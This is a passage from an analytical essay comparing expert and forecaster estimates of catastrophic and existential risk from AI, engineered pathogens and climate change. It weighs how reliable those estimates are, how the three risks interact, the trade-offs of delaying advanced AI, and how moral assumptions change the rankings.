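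The MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed a much broader group, 272 experts, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

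"Catastrophic" is a much lower bar here than in Ord's table. It could mean a million deaths (about 0.01% of humanity), a financial loss of more than $100 billion (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or great damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally serious, and that the percentages are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

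Some press accounts left out these distinctions. NDTV reported a single 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm, although the experts had given a separate probability for each risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is a good reason for stronger precautions, but the study was not about extinction.

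The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI that includes AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them to assume different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, when assuming slow progress, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. When assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert gave a 10% chance.

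If AI progress was rapid, the median expert also put the chance of such a disaster from any cause at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that total to AI, compared with about 30% if progress was slow. These experts therefore think AI's share of the danger depends on how good the technology becomes in the next few years. The published results do not divide the rest of the risk among warming, pathogens and war.

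### RAND's comparison

In 2022 the United States Congress ordered an assessment of risks that could seriously set back civilisation around the world. The research organisation RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). RAND compared six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural and man-made), and supervolcanoes.

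RAND's researchers reviewed what was known about how likely each hazard was, what harm it could do, how the risk might change over the next decade, and how good the evidence was. They expected the overall risk to grow, mainly because of human-made hazards. They did not produce one ranked list of extinction probabilities.

This approach is less convenient than Ord's for ranking the dangers, but it suits the evidence better. Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no such calculation exists for loss of control over AI. Printing probabilities for the two side by side can make them look equally reliable. However, a government still has to divide its budget, and officials who refuse to write down a probability will end up acting on one they have never examined.

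### The estimates side by side

| Source | Event | Period | Who was asked | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Ord himself | 2020 | AI 10%; engineered pandemics 3.3%; climate 0.1% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Carlsmith himself | 2022 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Halstead | Extinction caused directly by warming | All future time | Halstead himself | 2022 | About 0.001% at most |
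| Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Superforecasters | 2022 | Any cause 1%; AI 0.38%; engineered pathogens 0.01% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Experts in each field | 2022 | Any cause 6%; AI 3%; engineered pathogens 1% |
| Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters | 2022 | Any cause 9%; AI 2%; engineered pathogens 0.8% |
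| Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Experts in each field | 2022 | Any cause 20%; AI 12%; engineered pathogens 3% |
| RAND | Serious setback to civilisation worldwide | Next decade | RAND's researchers | 2024 | No common probability scale |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Extinction or similar loss of power, from AI | No end date | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
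| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar harm from AI | To late 2030 | 272 experts | Late 2025 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | Greatest risk from AI | Next ten years | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Named by 37.9%: misuse; by 20.4%: unintended goals |

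Ten per cent appears repeatedly in the table, but it refers to different events. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe within a century, the figure from researchers in the AI Impacts survey is for such a catastrophe at any time, and the MIT panel's might be for a very expensive accident before 2031.

### How far can anyone trust these forecasts?

People who forecast extinction don't get the kind of feedback that makes weather forecasters reliable, such as finding out the next day whether it rained. Even survival until 2100 would hardly settle the argument between the superforecasters and the experts. The superforecasters' 1% risk implies a 99% chance of survival and the experts' 6% implies 94%, so survival would be only about 1.05 times as likely if the superforecasters were right.

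The Forecasting Research Institute checked their shorter-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems solved enough problems to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On average, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought it unlikely that AI would score as well as it did on three standard tests by mid-2025, and the superforecasters were again further off.

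This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figure for AI. People who expected slow progress would naturally expect little danger this century, and the experts on the Institute's 2026 panel thought the risk of mass death was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. But winning a mathematics medal is very different from causing human extinction, so an error about the medal does not show how wrong the extinction forecast was. Across all the questions that could be checked, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants who worried more about extinction predicted short-term events about as well as those who worried less.

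The experts' higher figures may also partly reflect who chose the profession, as with people who take jobs in AI safety. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters.

AI Impacts emailed researchers, and only about 10% answered. About half of those gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similar. If only 30% of the people who didn't answer would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%. The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

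The survey has had hostile reviews. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about the 2023 round, cites critics who think speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes. This objection concerns how people use the result more than the result itself. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method seem weaker than it is, partly because the group's earlier descriptions were too short. A fuller description would help readers judge the sample, but not whether the respondents know anything about extinction.

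Pooling works best when people make independent mistakes. If n estimates each have the same amount of error, and the correlation between any two errors is r, they are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 241 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two.

In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the AI Impacts survey. Their answers probably reflect their training texts, which include published polls of experts, and the choices developers made in training them. The models' agreement with one another therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence. Human experts also read the same books and polls, so part of the agreement between Ord and later surveys may be due to Ord's influence.

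Most forecasts also include a guess about what people will do to prevent the disaster. A reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous AI. Such a person could put the risk at 2% because they expect strict laws, but much higher if asked to assume there would be none. Citing the 2% as a reason not to pass those laws would then be a mistake. Ord's lower estimate for climate change also depends partly on efforts to cut emissions.

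The numbers still have some use despite these weaknesses. An honest forecaster who says 3% is making a different claim from one who says 0.01%, and people can ask both for their reasons. But careful people's estimates differ so much that the second digit of any figure, and often the first, is uninformative.

### Engineered pathogens as a stand-in for one person

None of these sources estimates the probability that one person will end civilisation or the human species. The usual substitute is an estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens, because biology is the most plausible way for an individual to kill on that scale. But forecasters estimate that risk without separating out disasters caused by one person.

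The pathogen figures cover more than mass harm by one person. A government might build a biological weapon and use it in a war, or lose control of it. A large team doing research at a well-funded laboratory might release a virus by accident, and Ord says such research was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that concerned him most. He also points out that very few people want to cause a catastrophe. Much of his 1 in 30 could therefore come from governments and legitimate researchers.

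The figures also leave out some ways one person might cause mass harm, such as spreading a dangerous natural virus stolen from a freezer, sabotaging a power grid, or tricking two nuclear powers into a war. Harm by someone who needed an AI system's help might be counted under AI instead.

If lone actors accounted for a fifth of Ord's risk from engineered pandemics, they would pose a risk of about 0.7% this century, or 1 in 150, still well above his figure for climate change. Their share would have to fall below 3% for climate change to be the larger risk. A fifth of the superforecasters' figure would be 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The overall risk from engineered pathogens is therefore even more uncertain than the share of it that comes from individuals.

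### Which orderings hold up?

Ord and both groups in the tournament rank AI above engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe. An older, less formal poll, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom took at a conference in Oxford in 2008, gave the same order, with 5% for superintelligent AI and 2% for an engineered pandemic by 2100. People who disagree about most other questions share this ranking, though they may have influenced one another.

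The order could change depending on how forecasters classify a pandemic that someone creates with AI. In Ord's table and among the tournament's experts, pathogens would rank above AI if about a third of the AI risk came from such pandemics and was counted under pathogens instead. Among superforecasters, the share would have to be about half.

The evidence for ranking AI above global warming comes from fewer people, because the tournament and the surveys did not ask about climate in the same way. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from warming. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as high. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is only about four times Ord's 0.1% for climate, but Halstead's estimate for warming is a hundredth of Ord's.

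The order of pathogens and warming is less secure. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as climate change, but the superforecasters' figure for pathogens is a tenth of Ord's figure for climate, so combining those two figures would rank warming as the greater risk. They measure different outcomes, however. Ord also counts collapses from which humanity never recovers, while the superforecasters were asked only about extinction. If Halstead's figure for direct extinction from warming replaces Ord's, pathogens appear about ten times as dangerous as warming.

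The rankings are least reliable for disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. Superforecasters think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause such a disaster. Warming could also rank higher, since the famine or war it causes could kill a tenth of humanity without threatening the survivors with extinction, but none of these sources has estimates from the same people for all three dangers at that threshold.

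## Do the three risks make one another worse?

If climate stress increased the risk of an AI catastrophe by a relative 1%, Ord's estimate for AI would rise from 10% to 10.1%. That extra 0.1 percentage points would equal his whole estimate for climate change, so an indirect effect too small to notice could matter as much as the direct risk from climate change. Researchers have studied how weather affects civil war and how much electricity AI uses, but they have not measured how a hotter world would change the way people build AI or guard laboratories.

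### Climate and war

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined the results of 60 studies. They preferred studies that compared each place with itself at different times, so that lasting differences in wealth or government could not explain the result. When the weather was one standard deviation (a typical-sized departure from the local average) hotter than usual, or the rainfall that much more extreme, conflict between groups was about 14% more frequent. For a country with a 5% chance of civil war in a normal year, an increase of that size would raise the chance to about 5.7%.

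Buhaug and 25 colleagues disputed this in *One effect to rule them all?* (2014). They argued that the studies were too different to combine, and found no general effect of climate on civil conflict. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (2018), Adams, Ide and colleagues added that researchers have mostly studied places that were already violent or easy to get data from, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

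*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) describes a later structured exercise with eleven experts, including Burke and Buhaug. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty and weak government much more important. On average, they gave a 13% chance that 2 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4 °C.

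Even the famous claim that a drought helped to cause Syria's civil war by driving farmers into the cities is doubtful. *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby, Dahi and colleagues, 2017) found that far fewer people had moved than many writers had claimed, and found no solid evidence that their movement helped to start the war.

Warming will probably displace many people even if it starts few wars. The World Bank's *Groundswell* report (2021) projected that up to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of water shortages, poor harvests and rising seas. That would strain governments badly, but the World Bank estimated that early action could reduce the number by as much as 80%.

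All this evidence concerns civil wars and migration, mostly in poor countries. An existential catastrophe would more plausibly involve war between nuclear powers, which is too rare for anyone to test whether heat makes it more likely. South Asia is the most worrying place because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, share rivers and face dangerous heat. They signed a treaty on those rivers in 1960 and kept it through several wars. India suspended it in April 2025 in response to a terrorist attack, not a drought.

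State failure might also make mass harm by one person easier, since a bankrupt government cannot pay guards or inspect laboratories. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists went unpaid and thieves stole small amounts of nuclear material. No evidence has emerged that terrorists built a nuclear weapon from it, and the United States spent heavily to secure the stores and employ the scientists. The states most likely to fail because of drought have fewer advanced laboratories than the Soviet Union had. But this will matter less if biological techniques spread, and rich countries struggling with their own disasters might be less willing to pay for similar help.

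Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that temperature alone is a poor guide to these dangers. They think 3 °C of warming could be manageable in a world of cooperation, trust and shared wealth, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and autonomous weapons. This is plausible, and it means much of the extra danger depends on politics, which could improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the climate. Beard and Kemp do not estimate how much warming adds to the total risk.

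### AI's electricity and emissions

Data centres house the computers that run AI and most other online services. In its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or 3% of world demand. The agency's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 and attributed about three-quarters of the growth to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

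The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people are also giving AI more demanding work. Making a video or completing a long series of actions can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

Much of the new electricity will come from fossil fuels. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that, according to the November outlook, by 2030 coal will supply about half the power for AI data centres in China and gas will supply about 60% in the United States. The same outlook projects that emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030. In 2025, the IEA's *AI and climate change* put these emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. In its 2026 report, the agency expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

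UNEP's figures imply that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes every year from now until 2100, they would emit about 26 billion tonnes in total and add 0.013 °C. Even ten times as much would add only 0.13 °C. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) reports a separate International Monetary Fund estimate of 1.7 billion extra tonnes from AI alone between 2025 and 2030. The world emits that much from energy in about 16 days.

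AI may also reduce emissions. It can find methane leaks in satellite images, adjust heating and cooling in large buildings, and choose better routes for lorries. The IEA estimated that widely using existing AI applications could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it then expected data centres to emit. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the agency's figure as about 5% of energy-related emissions.

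The saving is possible, but the IEA did not forecast it. The IEA saw "no momentum" that would ensure such wide use, and warned that people might cancel some of the benefit, for example by switching from buses to self-driving cars. Economic growth could cancel more. In its 2026 report, the IEA calculates that if AI makes the world richer, that growth could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. If emissions rose in proportion from their 2024 level, they would increase by 350 to 1,400 million tonnes, and the higher figure would cancel the entire saving.

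If AI instead saved the full 1,400 million tonnes every year from 2035 to 2100, it would prevent about 0.05 °C of warming. UNEP's projections for current policies and for governments' net-zero targets differ by 0.7 °C, so what governments do about coal, oil and gas matters much more than today's uses of AI.

### Rivalry

Competition over AI could harm the climate more than AI's data centres do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggest in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that an AI arms race between states could hinder cooperation on other issues, make armed conflict more likely and divert money from reducing other dangers. The United States and China lead the race and are also the two largest emitters, so a dispute between them over computer chips might damage climate talks.

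Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. In November 2023, a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the two governments agreed to work together on renewable energy and methane. Their rivalry over technology did not prevent that agreement, though nobody knows whether they would have agreed to more without the rivalry.

Climate change could also increase the risk from AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that climate change might increase tension over water and other resources, and so encourage states to develop new technologies recklessly. A government that expects war has less reason to spend another six months testing a system its rival may already be using. McAleese does not estimate the size of the effect.

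### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

McAleese uses the distinction between state risks and transition risks from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, and it accumulates every year. For example, each century that humanity lives on one planet without a defence against asteroids brings another chance of a collision. A transition risk, which McAleese calls a step risk, comes from going through a dangerous change, such as the arrival of the first superintelligent system, and it does not accumulate in the years before that change.

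McAleese classes climate change as a state risk and superintelligence as a transition risk. He assumes that a superintelligence with good aims could remove all the other dangers, so humanity would face no further existential risk once it had survived the transition.

Neither label fits perfectly. Warming gets worse as carbon dioxide accumulates, so a year of delay in the 2080s may be more dangerous than one in the 2020s. Each year of emissions now adds about 0.02 °C, and the danger from that added warming lasts long after the year ends. AI would become a state risk if many organisations kept building powerful systems and any of them could make a fatal mistake. McAleese describes an extreme case in which computers become so cheap that anyone could create a superintelligence at home.

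Engineered pathogens have features of both a transition risk and a recurring one. McAleese treats synthetic biology as a transition that a superintelligence with good aims would probably help humanity survive. But if thousands of people gained the ability to make a deadly virus and no good defence existed, the risk would return every year.

### Delaying advanced AI by one year

If everyone delayed superintelligence by a year, the extra risk from climate change would be 0.001%, the yearly average of Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century. McAleese estimates that another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point, a thousand times as much. Including nuclear war, natural pandemics, asteroids and the other state risks raises the added risk from waiting to only about 0.003%.

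McAleese's figure of 1 percentage point a year is a guess based on two other guesses. The first is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose 50% as a middle figure between Ord's 10%, which already assumes a lot of work on safety, and the 90% or more that he thinks possible without such work. The second is that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. If the risk fell steadily over that time, as he supposes, it would fall by about 1 point a year.

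The estimate also depends on researchers using the extra year well, even though some of their work might not apply to the kind of system engineers eventually build. Less careful developers would have to stop too, or one of them might finish first. And the pause would have to leave the rest of the problem unchanged. McAleese worries that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper during that time, so that more organisations, including some that could not afford a safety team, could build a dangerous system afterwards.

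The argument that a year's delay adds climate risk also assumes that superintelligence would remove that risk, and would do so a year sooner if it weren't delayed.

McAleese counts the dangers from other new technologies separately. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen man-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if they are spread evenly. The table combines these figures with several assumptions about how a delay would affect AI safety. Only the first row uses McAleese's own estimate.

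| Effect of one year's delay on AI risk | Change in total risk, adding only climate | Change in total risk, adding all state risks and other new technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | −0.999 points | −0.92 points |
| Falls by 0.2 points (10% falling to zero over 50 years) | −0.199 points | −0.12 points |
| Does not change | +0.001 points | +0.08 points |
| Rises by 0.1 points because hardware is cheaper | +0.101 points | +0.18 points |

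If delay does not make AI safer, it slightly increases the total risk, mostly because of pathogens and other new technologies. Climate hardly affects the answer in any row. Even if Ord's climate figure were ten times too low, the extra risk from warming would be 0.01 percentage points a year. Someone who opposes a delay therefore needs to argue that it would be useless or harmful for AI safety, or that other technologies are very dangerous, because the direct risk from another year of warming is too small to support their case.

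The case for hurrying depends on the danger from those other technologies. If people built a safe superintelligence before engineered pathogens became easy to make, it might protect people from them, and humanity would face one dangerous change instead of several. McAleese points out that hurrying would leave less time to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, though he admits this would require a lot of international cooperation. The 0.08% may also overstate the risk from waiting, because AI can help attackers, and delaying AI would delay that help.

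A longer delay would not always be better, either. McAleese thinks state risks are so low that humanity could wait 1,000 years without much danger from them. But an 8% risk from other technologies in each of those ten centuries would add up to about 57%. Safety research would probably also become less productive as researchers solved the easier problems. If it removed 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, starting from 50%, the first year would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, but after about 120 years, another year of delay would add more risk from other sources than it removed from AI.

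### Would advanced AI settle the climate problem?

The IEA's estimate of 1,400 million tonnes leaves out discoveries that AI might make possible. Although AI's emissions savings are modest today, a system much better than people at science might design cheaper batteries, a practical fusion reactor, or an inexpensive way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Even if AI produces useful inventions, the factories and power lines needed to use them still have to be built. The companies building AI already face shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips, even though the five largest technology investors spend more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The IEA reports that energy companies see a lack of digital skills as the main obstacle to using more AI. A superintelligence that controlled many robots might overcome such limits, but an AI that only gave excellent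 scientific advice would not.

Governments would also have to use what AI invented. Beard and Kemp say that people already have the technology to stop causing climate change but lack the institutions to spread it fairly and fast enough. Solar power is cheap, yet governments protect coal mines to keep miners' votes. Technology that makes clean energy even cheaper can weaken this resistance but does not remove it.

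Some warming would be hard to undo in any case. The IEA's latest outlook projects at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. Carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but even on the agency's most ambitious pathway, warming would reach 1.7 °C and stay above 1.5 °C for decades (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*). Lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would require removing roughly as much carbon dioxide as the world emits in five years.

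An AI system might recommend a much faster way to cool the planet, such as spraying reflective particles, as in Kemp's imagined 2075. Beard and Kemp think this would probably reduce the risk in an average future but make the worst futures more dangerous, because a war could interrupt the spraying.

Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of solving the climate problem by 2050 has a reason to value emission cuts somewhat less, but not to abandon them. If AI does not solve it, the carbon dioxide emitted while people waited will still be in the air. Rushing AI development to save the climate makes even less sense on Ord's figures. If haste raised his 10% estimate of existential risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points, it would add as much existential risk as completely solving climate change would remove.

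### Would climate damage stop AI first?

Warming would have to do enormous damage soon to halt AI development. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. If temperatures rose steadily to UNEP's 2.8 °C in 2100, the world would be at about 1.7 °C in 2042. That is enough to cause deadly heatwaves and failed harvests, but none of the evidence on heat, crops or ocean currents suggests that the richest economies would collapse by then. Mint reports that about 80% of data centre capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union. All three can pay for cooling and imported food.

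The energy crisis of 2026 is a rough test of what a large shock does. Disruption around the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, caused what the IEA calls the "largest energy shock in history". Evans writes that the agency's main energy scenarios nevertheless changed little from the year before. The agency still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. An oil shortage differs from a ruined harvest, but AI's builders can evidently keep working through a severe disruption.

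Shortages of chips, delays in connecting to the grid, local opposition or a fall in the stock market are more likely than warming to slow AI in the next few years. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centres from their own funds, so construction depends heavily on investors' confidence. A climate disaster could frighten investors, but so could many other things. Warming is more likely to stop AI if superintelligence is a century away, because the damage would have longer to accumulate.

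A slowdown caused by disaster would also be a poor substitute for a planned delay. Governments short of food and money might cut safety research before military projects. McAleese thinks people suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try almost any technology that promised relief, which would make it harder to persuade them to wait for a safe one.

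## Which considerations besides probability change the ranking?

Someone could accept Ord's probabilities, which put AI first and climate change last, and still donate to climate work. They might care mainly about people alive today, prefer remedies that have already worked, or think that rich countries owe help to the people their emissions harm. Another donor who accepted the same probabilities might fund work on preventing engineered pathogens because so few people do it.

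### How many people would die?

One way to include severity is to compare expected deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 30 million. Some people who work on AI safety give far higher estimates. *The artificial intelligence crash* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10%, or over 800 million expected deaths. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about 50%, or 4 billion.

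80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Daniel Bressler, who projected that warming would cause 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if emissions stay high enough to raise temperatures by 4.1 °C, but 9 million if the rise is 2.4 °C. UNEP expects about 2.8 °C under current policies, which is much closer to the lower scenario. A straight line between Bressler's two figures gives 26 million deaths at 2.8 °C, which is probably too many because the harm grows faster at higher temperatures.

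| Danger | Assumption | Expected or projected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% chance of extinction (superforecasters) | 0.8 million |
| Global warming | 2.4 °C | 9 million |
| Global warming | 2.8 °C | About 26 million |
| AI | 0.38% chance of extinction (superforecasters) | 30 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% chance of extinction (biology experts) | 80 million |
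| Global warming | 4.1 °C | 83 million |
| AI | 10% chance of extinction | 800 million |

With the superforecasters' probability, AI ranks above warming of 2.4 °C, about level with 2.8 °C and well below 4.1 °C. With a probability of 10%, AI ranks far above everything else. The pathogen rows leave out disasters that some people survive. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so including these disasters adds at least 6 million expected deaths.

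The climate figures are uncertain too. Bressler counted only deaths from heat and left out floods, crop failures and unrest. 80,000 Hours also cites the World Health Organization's projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, and the Climate Vulnerable Forum's projection of 3.4 million a year by 2100.

The table's figures for warming and AI are also different kinds of number. The deaths Bressler estimates would almost certainly happen if the world warmed as much as he assumed. The 30 million deaths from AI are an average of a 99.62% chance that AI does not cause extinction and a 0.38% chance that it kills 8 billion people. Someone who wants to be confident of saving lives should therefore prefer to work on warming, while someone who is especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome should give AI more weight than the average implies.

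Counting years of life instead of deaths can change the order again, because heat mostly kills old people, whereas extinction would also kill every child. Suppose, for illustration, that the average victim loses 10 years of life to heat or 40 to extinction. Warming of 4.1 °C would then lead to 830 million lost years of life, and a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI would lead to an expected loss of 1.2 billion.

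### What changes when future generations count?

According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit expected most people to reject his view that killing the last 1% of humanity would be a greater loss than killing the other 99%. His view depends on the value of the people who would otherwise have lived later. The table uses Huemer's illustrative figure of 100 trillion future people and counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death.

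| Danger | Expected loss, present people only | Expected loss, with 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from 4.1 °C of warming by 2100 | 83 million | 83 million |
| Extinction that warming causes indirectly (0.01%) | 0.8 million | 10 billion |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens (0.01%) | 0.8 million | 10 billion |
| Extinction from AI (0.38%) | 30 million | 380 billion |

If future people count fully, AI moves from well below the hottest warming scenario to more than 4,000 times above it. The reason for worrying about warming also shifts, from the deaths Bressler projected to indirect extinction. The 0.01% risk of indirect extinction, a guess from 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, then matters over a hundred times as much as all those deaths.

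The ranking can reverse even if we don't assume a million-year future. A 0.38% risk equals 83 million expected deaths once about 22 billion lives are at stake, or the 8 billion people alive now plus another 14 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, those 14 billion would be born in a little over a century.

A modest discount on future lives can keep the ranking from flipping. Huemer's numbers imply 100 million births a year. If each year's births count 1% less than the previous year's, all future generations together count for about 10 billion people. The expected loss from AI is then 68 million, still below 83 million. Many philosophers reject this kind of discount because it values people less merely for being born later.

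Others deny that failing to be born harms anybody. On their view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills, so the first column is the right one. But this view also weakens the case against warming. Climate policy affects where people live and who they meet, and so which children are born. Hardly anyone alive in 2200 could say that today's emissions had made them worse off, because with different policies they would never have existed.

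People might also doubt that the future will be good, or that anyone can predictably influence it. 80,000 Hours accepts that such doubts are a reason to put more effort into relieving present suffering.

Warming will keep causing harm long after 2100. 80,000 Hours notes that a sea-level rise of one metre this century would lead to about ten metres over 10,000 years. Even so, if warming killed a million people a year for the next thousand years, the total would be a billion, far less than the expected loss from a small risk of extinction. Permanence therefore adds the most weight to the risk from AI, followed by pathogens if the biology experts' 1% estimate is right.

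### Which danger has the earliest deadline?

AI could cause its worst harm sooner than warming could. The essay *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive with the earliest dates for several climate tipping points, and concludes that AI is at least as dangerous as climate change and likely to arrive much sooner. AI researchers' forecasts support the claim about timing, giving even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042. The ice sheets would take centuries or millennia to melt. An engineered pandemic could happen at any time, or not at all.

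When deciding what to do, however, the last date on which action still helps matters more than the date of the harm. Johannes Ackva, who makes grants for climate work, told 80,000 Hours that much of the world's climate policy, technology and emissions could be settled within 10 to 15 years. He sees this as a reason for young people to hesitate before starting a climate career, because people usually have most influence after at least a decade in a field. The same deadline is a reason for a minister or a rich donor to act now. Timing therefore favours AI over climate change by less than the dates of the disasters suggest.

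### Certainty and harm that has already begun

In September 2026 the journalist Chico Harlan asked in the New York Times whether AI had overtaken climate change as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Ord told him that AI was the greater risk among things that could end humanity. The article also appeared in The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental politics in California, had written a week earlier that AI was taking all our attention. She argued that climate change was already killing people, citing the summer's heatwaves in Europe and an avalanche in Nepal, and that its existential threat was therefore not hypothetical.

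Ord compares dangers by their chance of ending humanity, while Stokes compares a present harm with a possible one. Heatwave deaths are very strong evidence that warming kills, but weak evidence that it could kill everyone. Ord's estimate is still no reason to leave people unprotected from the heat.

Ranking by present deaths puts warming above the other two dangers, but it puts several problems outside this comparison higher still. Tuberculosis killed about 1.28 million people in 2022 and outdoor air pollution about 4.7 million in 2021, far more than the World Health Organization's figure of 250,000 a year for warming. 80,000 Hours also notes that cold kills about nine times as many people as heat, so warming has so far reduced the total number of deaths from extreme temperatures. However, the people who die of heat are not the ones who survive milder winters, and the two groups may live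 in different countries, such as Pakistan and Norway.

AI has also already contributed to deaths. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) opens with a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in July. People sent the drone, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The article criticises newspapers for giving the attack only a few paragraphs while printing, by a count it calls unscientific, 156 articles about hosepipe bans. The attack shows that soldiers will let a machine choose whom to kill, but the drone was still carrying out an attack that people wanted.

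Certainty about the mechanism also favours ranking warming higher. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide heats the planet, and engineers know how to replace a coal plant. Harlan notes that even bold predictions of extinction by AI often lack details of how it would happen. In a climate newsletter, Bhattacharya and Bera called the widely quoted odds of 10% to 25% unscientific but high enough to take seriously.

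Someone who has already lowered her estimate of AI risk because the mechanism is speculative would count the same doubt twice if she then lowered AI's rank further for that reason. But she may still prefer climate work because she can predict its results. A donor can estimate how much warming a closed coal plant prevents, but nobody knows how much risk a research paper on AI safety removes.

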